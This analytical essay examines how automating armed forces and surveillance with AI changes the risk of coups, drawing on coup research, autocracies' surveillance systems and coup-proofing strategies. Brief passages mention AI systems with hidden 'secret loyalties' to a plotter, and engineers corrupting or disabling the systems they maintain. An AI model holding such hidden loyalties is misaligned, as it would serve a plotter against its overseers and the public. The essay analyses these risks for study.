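A machine that simply follows orders forms no such expectations, so a drone will not switch sides because other drones have, or stay in its hangar for fear of a court martial. The lieutenant's broadcast in Gabon would have had no effect on such machines. This protects the ruler against bluffing, which has been one of the easiest methods available to small groups. Plotters would instead have to turn the force against the ruler, withhold it or blind it.

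But the same machines would also remove the doubts that stopped the Soviet plotters, because a junta with a drone force would not have to wonder whether the drones would obey an order to attack the parliament. In Niger, the army's commanders chose not to fight partly because they did not want soldiers to kill one another. Machines would fight regardless, so the outcome would depend on which side could give them orders.

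A ruler's capture would be especially dangerous if the ruler's own credentials controlled the whole automated force, because the captors might then control it too. After soldiers seized Mali's president, Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, in August 2020, he announced his resignation on television, and everyone watching could tell that he had little choice. Officers who can see that a president is captive can ignore his orders, but a machine that checks only for his credentials would obey them.

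The machines' behavior without clear orders also matters. Davidson suggests in the AXRP interview that a plotter could take power with the secret loyalty of 10 percent of a military's AI systems if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Programmers might make inaction the default because it stops the machines from shooting at people when their orders conflict. But this would expose the ruler to the same passivity that let ten soldiers take power in Ghana in 1981. Machines that defended the palace against everyone by default would avoid this problem, but they would also protect a plotter who was already inside.

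In a partially automated force, the people who remain still play Singh's game. If five operators control 1,000 machines, a plotter can ignore the radio station and use the meeting trick in the control room. The plotter tells the operators on duty that the other shifts and the commander have already agreed, then waits to see whether anyone objects. The operators have less time to check the claim than a colonel in a distant garrison would, and fewer people to ask.

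More capable AI systems might form expectations too. A system that refuses illegal orders has to determine who the lawful ruler is, and during a coup it might have to rely on news reports and official announcements. False broadcasts could then mislead AI systems as well as officers, and might mislead every copy of a system at once.

### An operator with a general's firepower

An operator or a mid-level officer could command as much force through machines as a general commands through soldiers. Singh's theory implies that this person's coup would still have a lower chance of success than the 70 percent for generals. In that theory, generals succeed more often because they have the contacts and authority that make others accept a new ruler, and an operator who took over the machines would gain only firepower.

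Colonel Talat Aydemir, a mid-level Turkish officer, was in roughly this position in 1962. According to Hale, he had the support of crucial units in Ankara and at one point seemed ready to take the presidential complex. But the chief of the general staff, the prime minister and most of the armed forces opposed him, and he backed down to avoid a civil war. He tried again in 1963 with less support, failed, and was executed the following year.

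Albrecht and colleagues identified 477 attempted military coups between 1950 and 2017 and divided them by whether the leaders already belonged to the political elite, rather than by rank. They counted defence ministers, heads of the armed services and members of ruling juntas as elite officers, and everyone else, even some generals, as combat officers. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts and combat officers in 29 percent. Elite officers led only 40 percent of the attempts but about 64 percent of the successful ones.

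Most operators and engineers are outsiders in this sense, so the 29 percent figure is probably the better starting point for estimating their chances. It could still be too low, because outsiders have often failed when other units resisted them, and an operator who could switch those units off would not face the same resistance.

The success rates may also reflect when plotters choose to act. Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as the odds justify the risk, so the share of coups that succeed reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose more than how weak their targets are. A plotter who would lose three times as much from failure as they would gain from success should wait for a 75 percent chance of success, while one who would gain three times as much as they would lose should be willing to act at 25 percent. These thresholds are close to the actual success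 rates for elite and combat officers, respectively, and elite officers do have more to lose.

If Capozza is right, paying controllers well would make them behave more like generals. They would attempt fewer coups, but the attempts they made would be more likely to succeed. The ruler could then infer little from a long quiet period about how many controllers would act given a good opportunity.

In Capozza's model, a group's weight in a coup is also the product of its arms, its place in the chain of command and its closeness to the centre of power. Greater numbers alone add no weight. Controllers therefore carry more weight than a crowd, since they are few but may command many weapons. Palace guards carry even more because they have all three attributes.

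### Crowds as a signal to plotters

A large protest can help plotters with the problem that Singh describes. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to attempt a coup against the same leader. An official who thinks the leader is weak will hesitate to act alone, because the others may disagree. A protest publicly combines what many citizens know about the leader, so each official learns that the leader is unpopular and knows that the others have learned it too.

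This second kind of knowledge makes members of the elite react more strongly than the information alone would justify. Suppose a general reads a secret report that the public is furious, then sees a crowd that reveals the same thing. The report changes only the general's own opinion, while the crowd changes what the general expects everyone else to do. The model implies that protests should lead to coups more often where the media are free, because more people see them. Casper and Tyson tested this against data on protests and coups and found that media freedom does strengthen the link.

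Johnson and Thyne make a related argument about 1951 to 2005 in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*. They add that protests make foreign governments less likely to punish coup plotters, and expect the effect to be strongest when protests are peaceful or close to the capital. But a coup that follows a protest may not help the protesters. Albrecht and colleagues cite research that found coups triggered by uprisings were less likely than other coups to lead to democracy, since senior officers may remove a ruler to save the rest of the regime.

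In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025. On 11 October, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT urged other troops to disobey orders to fire and joined the crowd in the capital. The next day the unit claimed command of the armed forces. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October, after parliament voted to impeach him, Colonel Michael Randrianirina announced that the military was taking power. CAPSAT had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, also during mass protests.

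The crowd may have given Colonel Randrianirina the idea of a coup, or only the opportunity for one. Either way, a surveillance system that kept the protesters at home would probably have protected Rajoelina from the coup too.

This affects the worked example in the previous section, where half automation was safest because insider risk grew quickly after that point. Suppose a third of the insider risk at each level of automation depends on crowds, and that this third falls in proportion to the risk of mass defection. Insider risk would then be 4.2 percent instead of 5 percent at half automation, and 6.25 percent instead of 9 percent at nine-tenths. Total risk would be 7.0 percent at half automation and 6.7 percent at nine-tenths, so the ruler would be slightly safer with the more automated force.

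The benefit to the ruler depends on the type of automation. Surveillance that stops crowds from forming removes a sign to officers that the ruler is in trouble, but if armed robots attack a crowd in the main square, the bloodshed may be an even clearer sign. Plotters can also coordinate around other public events, such as a military defeat or, as in Gabon, an election result that few people believe.

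Controllers may be able to coordinate without a crowd in the streets. If twenty people in a control room see the same data on public anger, each knows that the other nineteen have seen it. The data can give them the shared knowledge that officers across the country get from a protest. A ruler who hides discontent from the army by preventing protests may therefore leave the controllers as the only group that can coordinate around it. The ruler could show each controller only part of the data, but then fewer people could notice a real uprising in time.

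### What guards can do that engineers cannot

The guards in all these cases could use force in person. Tchiani's soldiers kept Bazoum in his house, and Diem's guards held a perimeter until help arrived. Engineers would need someone else to arrest the ruler, which is a serious limitation if capturing the ruler raises a coup's chance of success from 25 to 84 percent.

Guards can also defend themselves while they bargain. The Praetorians auctioned the throne from a fortified camp, and nobody in Rome was strong enough to remove them. Engineers who made a similar demand could be arrested the same day. They might threaten that the system will fail without them, but this works only if the ruler believes them and cares more about keeping the system running than about punishing them.

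Living in barracks also makes it easier for guards to plot. They eat and train together, so they learn which of their comrades share a grievance, and the whole unit can act at once. The engineers who maintain an automated force may work for different ministries and companies and never meet, which makes a plot among them harder to organise.

Engineers have a longer reach than a palace guard because their access can extend to distant garrisons. A palace guard's power ends a short distance from the palace, and Julianus fell because the Praetorians did not control the legions that mattered.

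Support staff are sometimes armed soldiers themselves. CAPSAT handles personnel, administration and technical services for Madagascar's army. Its soldiers are not the army's main combat troops, but they had weapons, military ranks and a base near the centre of the capital. A ruler who puts engineers in uniform, arms them and houses them together to watch them more closely would give them much of what they lack for a coup.

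## How far have regimes gone, and how do they treat their technicians?

By late 2026, several autocracies had automated much of how they watched their citizens and a little of how they punished them, but they still relied on people to use force. The engineers behind these systems can therefore disable a ruler's surveillance more easily than they can turn weapons on the ruler.

### What is in use and what is planned

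Most of the table comes from The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, a summer 2026 survey of six autocracies. The last two rows come from official announcements.

| Country | System | Status in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | More than 600 million cameras, with software that recognises faces and gaits and flags unusual gatherings | In use | Police respond to the alerts |
| China | Online censorship software that can read sarcasm, distorted images and voice messages | In use | Censors train the software and decide the hardest political cases |
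| Iran | Cameras that identify women without headscarves | In use | Very little for minor penalties |
| Belarus | More than 13,000 cameras linked to the security service's biometric databases | In use | Officers search homes and make arrests |
| Russia | A national platform for the country's 15 million cameras | About 7 percent connected to AI in May | Police watch the other feeds and make arrests |
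| Russia | Pauk, a system to monitor the media and forecast protests | Suspended | Duty officers write the daily summaries |
| Turkey | Software that profiles people for links to terrorism | In development | Police and prosecutors build the cases |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | AI agents for half of government operations | Target for April 2028 | Staff are training to use the agents |
| Dubai | Automation of police and field operations | Under discussion in June | Not yet clear |

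Russia's 7 percent is still about a million cameras. Pauk failed because its contractor, the Kazan company Mikord, could not connect a language model to both public news and the closed network of the FSB, Russia's security service. According to The Insider, Mikord had won large state contracts through ties to former senior officials. This suggests that rulers can face the same trade-off between loyalty and competence when choosing contractors as when choosing generals.

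In Belarus, the security services have used AI to identify people in footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests, including some with partly covered faces, and courts have sent people to prison years after they marched. A ruler who can do this can let a crowd go home and arrest its members later, if the government survives the protest.

Censorship is the clearest case of machines replacing people. Chinese internet companies used to employ thousands of moderators to catch jokes and doctored images that simple filters missed, and they now need far fewer. But nobody would have asked those moderators to confront a crowd, so replacing them does little to reduce the risk of mass defection.

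These tools have spread well beyond the countries in the table. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, find that 91 countries scored above the mean level of digital repression in 2025, up from 86 in 2021, while the mean rose from 0.12 to 0.16. They think AI is a big part of the reason. But the index also covers censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, so it does not isolate the effect of AI.

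Even in China, the Communist Party's control still rests on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, as Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. They also note that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising. Surveillance may still have prevented some protests, and many of the protests that do occur are about local grievances such as unpaid wages, which threaten the leadership much less than a march on the capital would.

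### Punishment without police

Iran's headscarf system goes furthest towards removing people from enforcement. When a camera identifies a woman with uncovered hair in a car or a shopping centre, the system can fine her, block her bank account or send her a court summons without involving the police. This partly answers Lian's last-mile argument, because a bank can freeze an account without sending anyone to her door. But the police still have to fetch anyone who ignores the summons.

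The cameras did not stop the uprising of January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 of Iran's provinces. Lian and co-author Jason Anastasopoulos write that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Iran's rulers thus responded to the crisis by bringing in more people rather than more machines. Foreign fighters have no relatives or neighbours in the crowd, so a ruler who fears mass defection has a reason to use them, though that may not have been the motive here.

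### Machines that use force

Security forces have used robots and drones against people, but in the well-documented cases a person decided when to use force. In 2016, police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive charge carried by a remotely steered bomb-disposal robot. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. By 2022 they had installed turrets in the West Bank that track people with AI and fire tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets when a soldier gives the command. Police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou have patrolled with a spherical robot that, according to its maker, can carry tear gas and net launchers.

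The best-known possible exception comes from the war in Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that armed drones had hunted retreating fighters there the year before and could attack without a link to an operator. Experts still disagree about whether the drones actually attacked without one.

The Insider's survey mentions no police machine that uses force without an operator. But the survey focuses on surveillance and propaganda, and a government might keep such a weapon secret, so one may already be in use.

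Remotely operated weapons could still reduce the risk of mass defection if their operators refuse orders less often than officers in the street do. None of these deployments is large enough to show whether operators refuse less often.

### The UAE's plan for AI agents

The most ambitious announcement concerns civil administration. In April 2026, the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would run on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, within two years. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the agents. This gives ministers a reason to use generous measures of adoption. A ministry could reach 50 percent by automating hundreds of simple permits while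 people kept making every important decision.

So far there is more evidence of preparation than of deployment. In August, more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop that *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes as the operational start of the project's strategic track. Ata reports in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* that in late November, seven months into the two-year period, the government announced partnerships with nine technology companies to help train federal staff. The training programme is for more than 80,000 employees and does not suggest that the government expects to do without them soon.

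Dubai's police have discussed the same 50 percent target. *Dubai Police maps out AI‑driven digital transformation plan* (2026) covers a council meeting that also considered faster automation of "police and field operations". It does not specify which operations, which could range from scheduling patrols to dispatching drones.

Gunitsky notes that Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. What happened to Pauk is a reason to treat such forecasts with caution.

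### Why Russia courts its programmers

Gunitsky treats Russia's privileges for technology workers as a sign that the regime knows how hard its digital praetorians would be to replace. On 2 March 2022, a week after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Vladimir Putin signed an order granting generous privileges (President of Russia, *Executive Order on measures to boost IT industry in Russia*, 2022). It required the government to cut the profit tax of accredited IT companies to zero until the end of 2024, arrange loans for them at under 3 percent interest, and fund better pay and housing for their staff. It also exempted their employees from compulsory military service until the age of 27, provided they stayed with such a company.

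Many programmers were leaving Russia at the time. AFP's *Russia 'postpones' military service for IT specialists* (2022) reports that a decree issued at the end of March put the deferment into effect for IT specialists with a university degree and at least a year's work at an IT company. When Putin ordered a partial mobilisation that September, the defence ministry exempted IT specialists from that too.

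Much of the package is still in place. By July 2026, 100,000 IT specialists had taken out subsidised mortgages (CNews, *Ministry of Digital Development*, 2026). The government's draft budget that autumn kept the industry's tax breaks in full (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Government to keep tax breaks for the IT industry*, 2026).

Officials gave economic reasons from the start. In the Russian government's *Government Meeting* (2022), Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said the aims were to keep the industry growing under sanctions, keep information infrastructure running and retain skilled staff. He added that software developers had been receiving substantial tax breaks since 2021, before the exodus. The same meeting also covered help for farmers, small businesses and suppliers of medicines. In September, the defence ministry said it wanted to keep high-tech industries and the financial system working,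 according to TASS's *Defense Ministry lists categories of Russians exempt from partial mobilization*.

A government that feared its engineers would be unlikely to admit it, so its choice of beneficiaries is better evidence than its speeches. A ruler worried about the people who control its security systems would favour those who maintain police databases and camera networks. Russia's tax breaks instead go to accredited companies that earn enough of their revenue from IT, whether they make accounting software or supply facial recognition. The list of professions eligible for deferral from mobilisation was even broader. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Summary of mobilization in Russia for 26th-27th of September* (2022) counts 195 of them, including journalism, design and linguistics.

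The protection was also unreliable. A 33-year-old IT specialist who worked on Russia's Mir payment system received his call-up on 23 September 2022 and died in combat on 13 October. His family's lawyer said he had been entitled to a deferment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In June 2026, CNews' *The authorities warn* (2026) reported that nearly 3,000 companies could lose their accreditation because they had not yet applied to confirm it, and their employees would then lose the deferment and the mortgage subsidy. A regime that thought these employees could decide who holds power would probably take more care not to anger them over paperwork.

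The need to keep the economy and the war effort running therefore explains the privileges at least as well as fear of a coup does. The privileges still affect the danger from controllers, because they enlarge the pool of engineers who could replace a disloyal one and give the state leverage over young programmers, who become liable for conscription if they lose their jobs.

### What happened to Zero Trust

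China's Zero Trust system, which flagged officials for corruption, is better evidence of fear, though not of technicians. The fullest account is the South China Morning Post's *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*, from early February 2019. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies built the system. It looked for signs such as a sudden rise in savings or a new car in a relative's name, and estimated the chance of corruption. If the estimate passed a threshold, it alerted the authorities, but people made the final decisions.

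Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials from 2012 onwards, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The figures don't make the system look exceptional, despite the headline's question about whether it was too efficient. The party disciplined more than 1.4 million people over roughly the same period, so Zero Trust accounted for about 0.6 percent of them while covering about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. The comparison is rough because the trial took place in poor, remote counties and may not have run everywhere for the whole period.

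The designers chose those places to avoid provoking powerful officials, but they still met resistance. Officials did not want to hand over data, though they usually gave in under pressure, and some questioned whether the system could legally access the databases. By the time of the report, Mayang, Huaihua and Li county had already switched it off. None of the local governments explained their decision, but one researcher suggested that they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". Fear of exposure is a plausible motive, but the system was also poor at explaining its results, so inspectors had to check each one.

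The engineers took no part in this resistance. They worked with the party's inspectors, and nothing in the account suggests that the leadership distrusted them. In Guizhou province, another system tracked the movements of every police officer. Both systems monitored officials and enforcers, and neither seems to have been designed to monitor its own operators.

The officials' victory did not last everywhere. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that after Xi Jinping called in January 2025 for better anti-corruption tools, the authorities issued guidelines for AI checks on public bidding. That month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged several tenders.

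### What suppliers and their governments can withhold

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused Pentagon contract terms that it said did almost nothing to prevent the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary declared it a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries. *When the Guardrails Come Off* (Ryan, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified military networks within hours and said that it too opposed both uses.

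Anthropic withheld permission for certain uses but did not switch anything off. According to the lawsuit it filed on 9 March, the military used its tools in a major air attack on Iran even as the government moved to ban them. The episode shows that a supplier can refuse to take part in work a ruler might want to automate, but leaves open whether it could stop an operation under way, because Anthropic did not try. The company lost federal business by refusing, and the Pentagon had another supplier ready. A small autocracy that depended on one foreign company would have been in a much weaker position than the Pentagon.

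The US export-control order of June 2026 left customers no time to find a replacement. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and had to abruptly disable the two models it covered, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the ban extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards, though Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details.

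Foreign customers regained access on 1 July, 19 days later. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government had let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos again in the preceding week. DW reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, so switching to a competitor might not have helped.

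A coup can be over in a day, so a ruler whose police relied on one of these models to sort their alerts could have been very vulnerable. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the police could have switched to an older one if their engineers had prepared for it. The order shows that a supplier's government can cut off a foreign customer within hours. It had nothing to do with any foreign ruler's police, though, so it doesn't show that Washington would do this to help a coup or an uprising.

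Having a data centre on its own soil gives a regime little protection by itself. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, and an order like the one in June could apply to them there. Five of the nine companies helping to train the UAE's officials are also foreign: Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture.

A ruler can prevent a foreign supplier from switching off surveillance software by running it on the state's own servers. According to The Insider, authoritarian governments already run camera and biometric systems on closed networks with no internet connection. But someone at home has to maintain those servers and update the models, so the ruler depends on a small domestic staff instead.

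### No coup by controllers yet

There is no coup on record by the controllers of an automated force, but this is weak evidence of how likely one would be. In the earlier worked example, automating half the force raised the yearly risk from insiders by two percentage points. If controllers had a 2 percent chance of overthrowing a ruler in any given year, and ten regimes had run such forces for five years each, there would still be a 36 percent chance of seeing no such coup. That chance would fall to 5 percent after about 150 years of rule. People still apply almost all of the force in every known regime, so the relevant experience is close to zero.

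Regimes have more experience with surveillance. China has run large digital surveillance systems for over a decade without any publicly known attempt by their engineers to bring down the leadership. This is modest evidence that engineers who can only cut off a ruler's information rarely start a coup by themselves. But they might help someone else's coup undetected. If an engineer delayed a warning to help a general, historians would attribute the coup to the general, and the delay might look like a technical fault.

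Controllers have misused an automated system for smaller ends. During the pandemic, a health code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel in China. In 2022, depositors who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to protest, and local officials stopped them from travelling by turning their codes red. Lian and Anastasopoulos cite this as proof that the codes were open to political manipulation. The officials acted against citizens, not Beijing, and the authorities later punished five of them. They were caught because the depositors saw their codes change and complained publicly, but a ruler who never receives a warning may not notice the misuse until it is too late.

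## How would a ruler's defences against coups have to change?

Rulers developed their defences against coups to control officers who command soldiers. A plotting officer has to recruit other officers and move units across a city without being blocked, and most coup-proofing makes one of these steps harder. The controllers of a partially automated force may need few accomplices and no troop movements. Some of the old methods therefore lose much of their value, although others are easier to apply to a few hundred technicians than to an army.

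### The Middle Eastern model

Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states, and about half succeeded. Syria and Iraq were among the most coup-prone countries in the world. Yet Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in Syria in 1970, and Saddam Hussein, who became president of Iraq in 1979, were still in office when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) described how they and the Saudi royal family had protected themselves. All three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives and members of trusted communities. They built a second army beside the regular one, and several security agencies that watched the army and each other. They also trained their regular officers well and spent heavily on all these measures.

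Quinlivan argues that training officers makes coups harder, even though some of those officers may become plotters. A skilled officer who expects to fight the second army will want several units on his side, which requires more conspirators and more messages that the security agencies can intercept. Training engineers may instead make coups easier, because a skilled engineer can do work that would otherwise take several people and can rehearse the plan on a copy of the system.

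Albrecht (2015) finds in *The Myth of Coup-proofing* that coups in the Middle East became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but that the risk of a ruler falling to one stayed high even after many years in power. On this view, coup-proofing delays coups but doesn't make officers any less inclined to plot.

### Rival forces

Counterbalancing means keeping rival armed forces outside one another's command so that each can block the others. According to Quinlivan, a second force needs to be strong enough, and close enough to the palace, to fight disloyal troops there, but it need not be able to win a civil war. It should report directly to the ruler, bypassing the defence ministry. Saudi Arabia recruits its National Guard from tribes that fought for the kingdom's founder, and placed the Guard's main garrisons between the capital and the regular army.

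In Syria in 1984, one of the forces Asad used as counterweights became a threat to him, and the others contained it. While Asad was recovering from an illness, his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades known as the Defence Companies, appeared ready to take over. Asad brought other special units into Damascus, and the two sides faced each other for over a month until Rifaat backed down at a meeting with his brother.

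The best evidence on whether counterbalancing works in general comes from the political scientist Erica De Bruin. In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), she combined data on security forces in many countries with 16 case studies, and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the coup, and less because plots are hard to coordinate across separate forces. But counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year.

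In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), De Bruin attributes these coup attempts to resentment in the regular army. Her later book covers Ghana, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. Nkrumah had removed his guard regiment from the army's command before officers overthrew him in 1966. De Bruin also finds that a coup attempt is more likely to escalate into civil war when there is an armed counterweight. A reviewer with a book note on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had already concluded from separate research that counterbalancing does little to prevent coups.

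Machines change why counterbalancing works. A drone has no stake in its unit's survival, so it will resist a coup only if its controllers tell it to. Those controllers may have less reason to resist than rival soldiers do, especially if they studied or worked with the engineers on the other side. Barriers between the forces matter more than they did in De Bruin's cases, because they stop a plotter in one network from getting into the other and taking both.

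Suppose a team of engineers can reach every machine in a fleet of 1,000, and there is a 4 percent chance each year that someone on the team will use this access to carry out a successful coup. The ruler then splits the machines into two fleets of 500, with separate software and separate teams, and each year there is a 4 percent chance that someone on a given team will seize that team's fleet. The chance of losing both fleets in the same year is 0.16 percent, but the chance of losing exactly one is 7.68 percent. If the loyal fleet wins three-quarters of the fights that follow, the yearly risk of a successful coup falls to about 2.1 percent. If it wins only half of them, the risk is 4 percent, the same as with a single fleet.

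Two fleets are worse than one if both take their updates from the same server, because an engineer on either team may be able to seize all 1,000 machines. Twice as many people then have that power, and the yearly risk rises to 7.84 percent. Even with separate servers, both fleets could share a hidden flaw if one company supplied their AI. Forethought's researchers warn of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent master. A ruler who wants the fleets to be real rivals therefore needs two AI suppliers, and few countries have even one of their own.

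Some of the old barriers are physical and would still work. Quinlivan notes that the Saudi air force commonly restricts fuel for training flights, which limits how far a disloyal pilot can fly. A ruler could similarly give drones in the provinces batteries too small for them to reach the capital, but then they couldn't reinforce the capital's police against a crowd.

Powell (2017) argues in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* that coup-proofing contributes to rebellion when the danger of a coup is high, because the ruler hesitates to send the best units away from the palace. If protests broke out in another city, a ruler with a single trusted drone fleet would likewise have to choose between sending it there and keeping it at the palace.

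### Relatives and loyal mediocrities

Rulers who recruit security forces from their own family, tribe or sect have always been limited by the size of that group. Quinlivan estimates that forcibly keeping order can take as many as 20 members of the security forces per 1,000 people, compared with slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 in the United States. Syria's Alawites, the Asads' own minority, made up 12 percent of the population. Even if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied only 13.7 members per 1,000 Syrians.

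Saddam's tribe was only about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. In a country of 20 million, that is 20,000 people, of whom about 2,800 would be men aged 20 to 39. That is enough men to guard a palace but too few to police a country. When the war with Iran made Saddam expand the Republican Guard from one brigade to 28, he had to recruit far outside his inner circle.

Automation relaxes this limit. If a few hundred controllers can run the force, even a small tribe can fill every position, and a ruler no longer needs to rely on a large minority. But the tribe may not have enough engineers. If one in 100 of those 2,800 men could do the work, there would be 28 candidates, and some might prefer to work abroad. The ruler could also recruit women and older men, or pay for relatives to study, but training a good engineer takes years.

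The ruler would then face a more severe trade-off between loyalty and competence. A loyal but mediocre officer can still hold a checkpoint, and his mistakes mostly affect his own unit, but a mediocre engineer's mistake can reach every machine. If a software update has 20 steps that must all go right, an engineer who gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete it correctly 82 percent of the time, while one who gets each step right 95 percent of the time will succeed only 36 percent of the time. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide.

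Frequent failures would also give a saboteur cover, because one more outage would not look suspicious. Saddam put competence first when he was in danger of losing the war with Iran. After a meeting about that risk in March 1987, his regime transferred many capable officers to the Republican Guard and drafted college students into it. He could do this partly because he kept some Guard units in Baghdad to protect him. A ruler with one automated force and one team of engineers cannot put competent people in some units and trusted people in others.

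Kinship also does not always make relatives loyal to the ruler personally, as Rifaat showed in Syria and General Nguema in Gabon. A cousin who runs the drones has a better claim to take over than other engineers because of the family name.

### Does automation ease Greitens's trade-off?

Splitting the security forces into rival agencies and staffing them from a narrow, trusted group may protect a ruler from coups, but the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016) that both measures make the forces worse at controlling the population. She calls this the coercive dilemma. A ruler who mainly fears an uprising, rather than a coup, needs a single, well-coordinated apparatus that recruits from the whole society.

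Feaver, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 26*, discuss her reasons. Rival agencies withhold information from one another and spend time spying on each other instead of on the public. They may also use more violence to impress the ruler. Agents from a narrow group know little about other communities and have fewer social ties to restrain them, so they miss early signs of unrest and respond too harshly when it appears. In 2011, security forces in the Syrian town of Dara'a brutalised several teenagers over fairly mild graffiti, which helped to set off a national uprising.

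The reviewers doubt the choice is so stark. Risa Brooks points out that some communist governments in Eastern Europe prevented coups with a centralised apparatus that party officials monitored closely. Jasen Castillo adds that Hitler and Stalin guarded against both coups and revolts. Greitens replies that the dilemma is a matter of degree, and that payoffs and party control usually accompany rival agencies and narrow recruitment instead of replacing them. She acknowledges that this is partly intuition, because nobody has the international data to test it.

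Automation could ease the information part of the dilemma. A secret police recruited from one sect has few informants outside that sect, but a camera records everyone who walks past, regardless of who monitors it. A ruler could also give rival agencies copies of the same footage, so that none depends on what the others choose to share, while still dividing the weapons among them.

However, an engineer who corrupts a shared feed can blind every agency at once. Separate feeds would prevent this but bring back the gaps that Greitens describes. People also have to interpret the footage, and officers who know little about a community may mistake a funeral procession for a demonstration. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to alternate between flagging too many people, which causes a backlash, and abruptly loosening the system. Carrozza and colleagues observe that surveillance has not ended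 protest in China.

The effect on violence is less clear. Robots do not compete for promotion, but the commanders of rival fleets might, and each could use force harshly to prove the fleet's worth. But the commenter on Roff's Duck of Minerva post suggested that riot-control robots could rely more on non-lethal force, since no officer's life would be at risk. Protesters would then have fewer deaths to rally around. A ruler who wanted this benefit would have to order restraint, and fragmented agencies have often had reasons to ignore such orders.

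### Rotation and purges

Besides rotating officers, rulers purge the ones they distrust, as Asad did after the 1984 confrontation. He put his brother Rifaat and other senior officers on a plane to Moscow, and later recalled the others but left Rifaat in exile. He then reduced the Defence Companies to an ordinary division with ordinary pay. Rifaat could not resist because Asad's other units already held Damascus.

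Purges are dangerous for a ruler who is already weak. In Feaver and colleagues' roundtable, Joseph Wright cites research by Jun Koga Sudduth showing that dictators are more likely to reorganise their security forces when the risk of a coup is low, because officers who feel threatened can strike back. Greitens and Sudduth both find that dictators make most of these changes in their first three years, before the security agencies become powerful enough to protect their own positions.

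Engineers become harder to remove as the force comes to depend on them, so a ruler who wants to purge them is safer doing it before automation has gone far. After that, a purge can disable the force. Only another engineer can cancel the dismissed engineers' access, and this has to happen before they hear the news. The ruler therefore needs at least one ally on the technical staff, and that ally will then have more power over the system than any of the dismissed engineers had.

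Rotating operators is simple, since many people can learn to direct a few drones, but rotating engineers is more expensive. Suppose a force needs 12 fully trained engineers, each stays for two years, and each takes six months to learn the system. A quarter of the staff is always learning, so the ruler has to employ 16 people to have 12 who are fully trained. Over ten years, 80 people will have held these jobs, and 64 of them will have left.

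Those former engineers protect the ruler against a walkout, because some could return in an emergency. But they also know the system's weaknesses, and the ruler no longer pays or watches them. Retired officers pose the same problem for a human army, but they cannot take their regiment's weapons home, whereas a former engineer may still know how to get into the network.

### What money can buy

Money protects a ruler best when the recipients would lose it under a successor. Quinlivan describes how Syria, which had less oil than Iraq or Saudi Arabia, rewarded important supporters with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling. These privileges were worth little to anyone who fell out with the regime. In Egypt, Hosni Mubarak avoided a coup for three decades through what Brooks calls a "grand bargain" with the army, which gave officers a large stake in the economy.

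The bargain did not protect Mubarak from the 2011 uprising. Wealth gives officers a reason not to plot, but it gives them no reason to fight for a ruler if they can keep it without him. Egypt's army could expect to keep its businesses after Mubarak, and it let him fall. Bou Nassif argues in *Endgames* that each regime's earlier coup-proofing shaped what its officers did in the uprisings of that year, and that no uprising can bring down an autocracy whose armed forces stay united and loyal.

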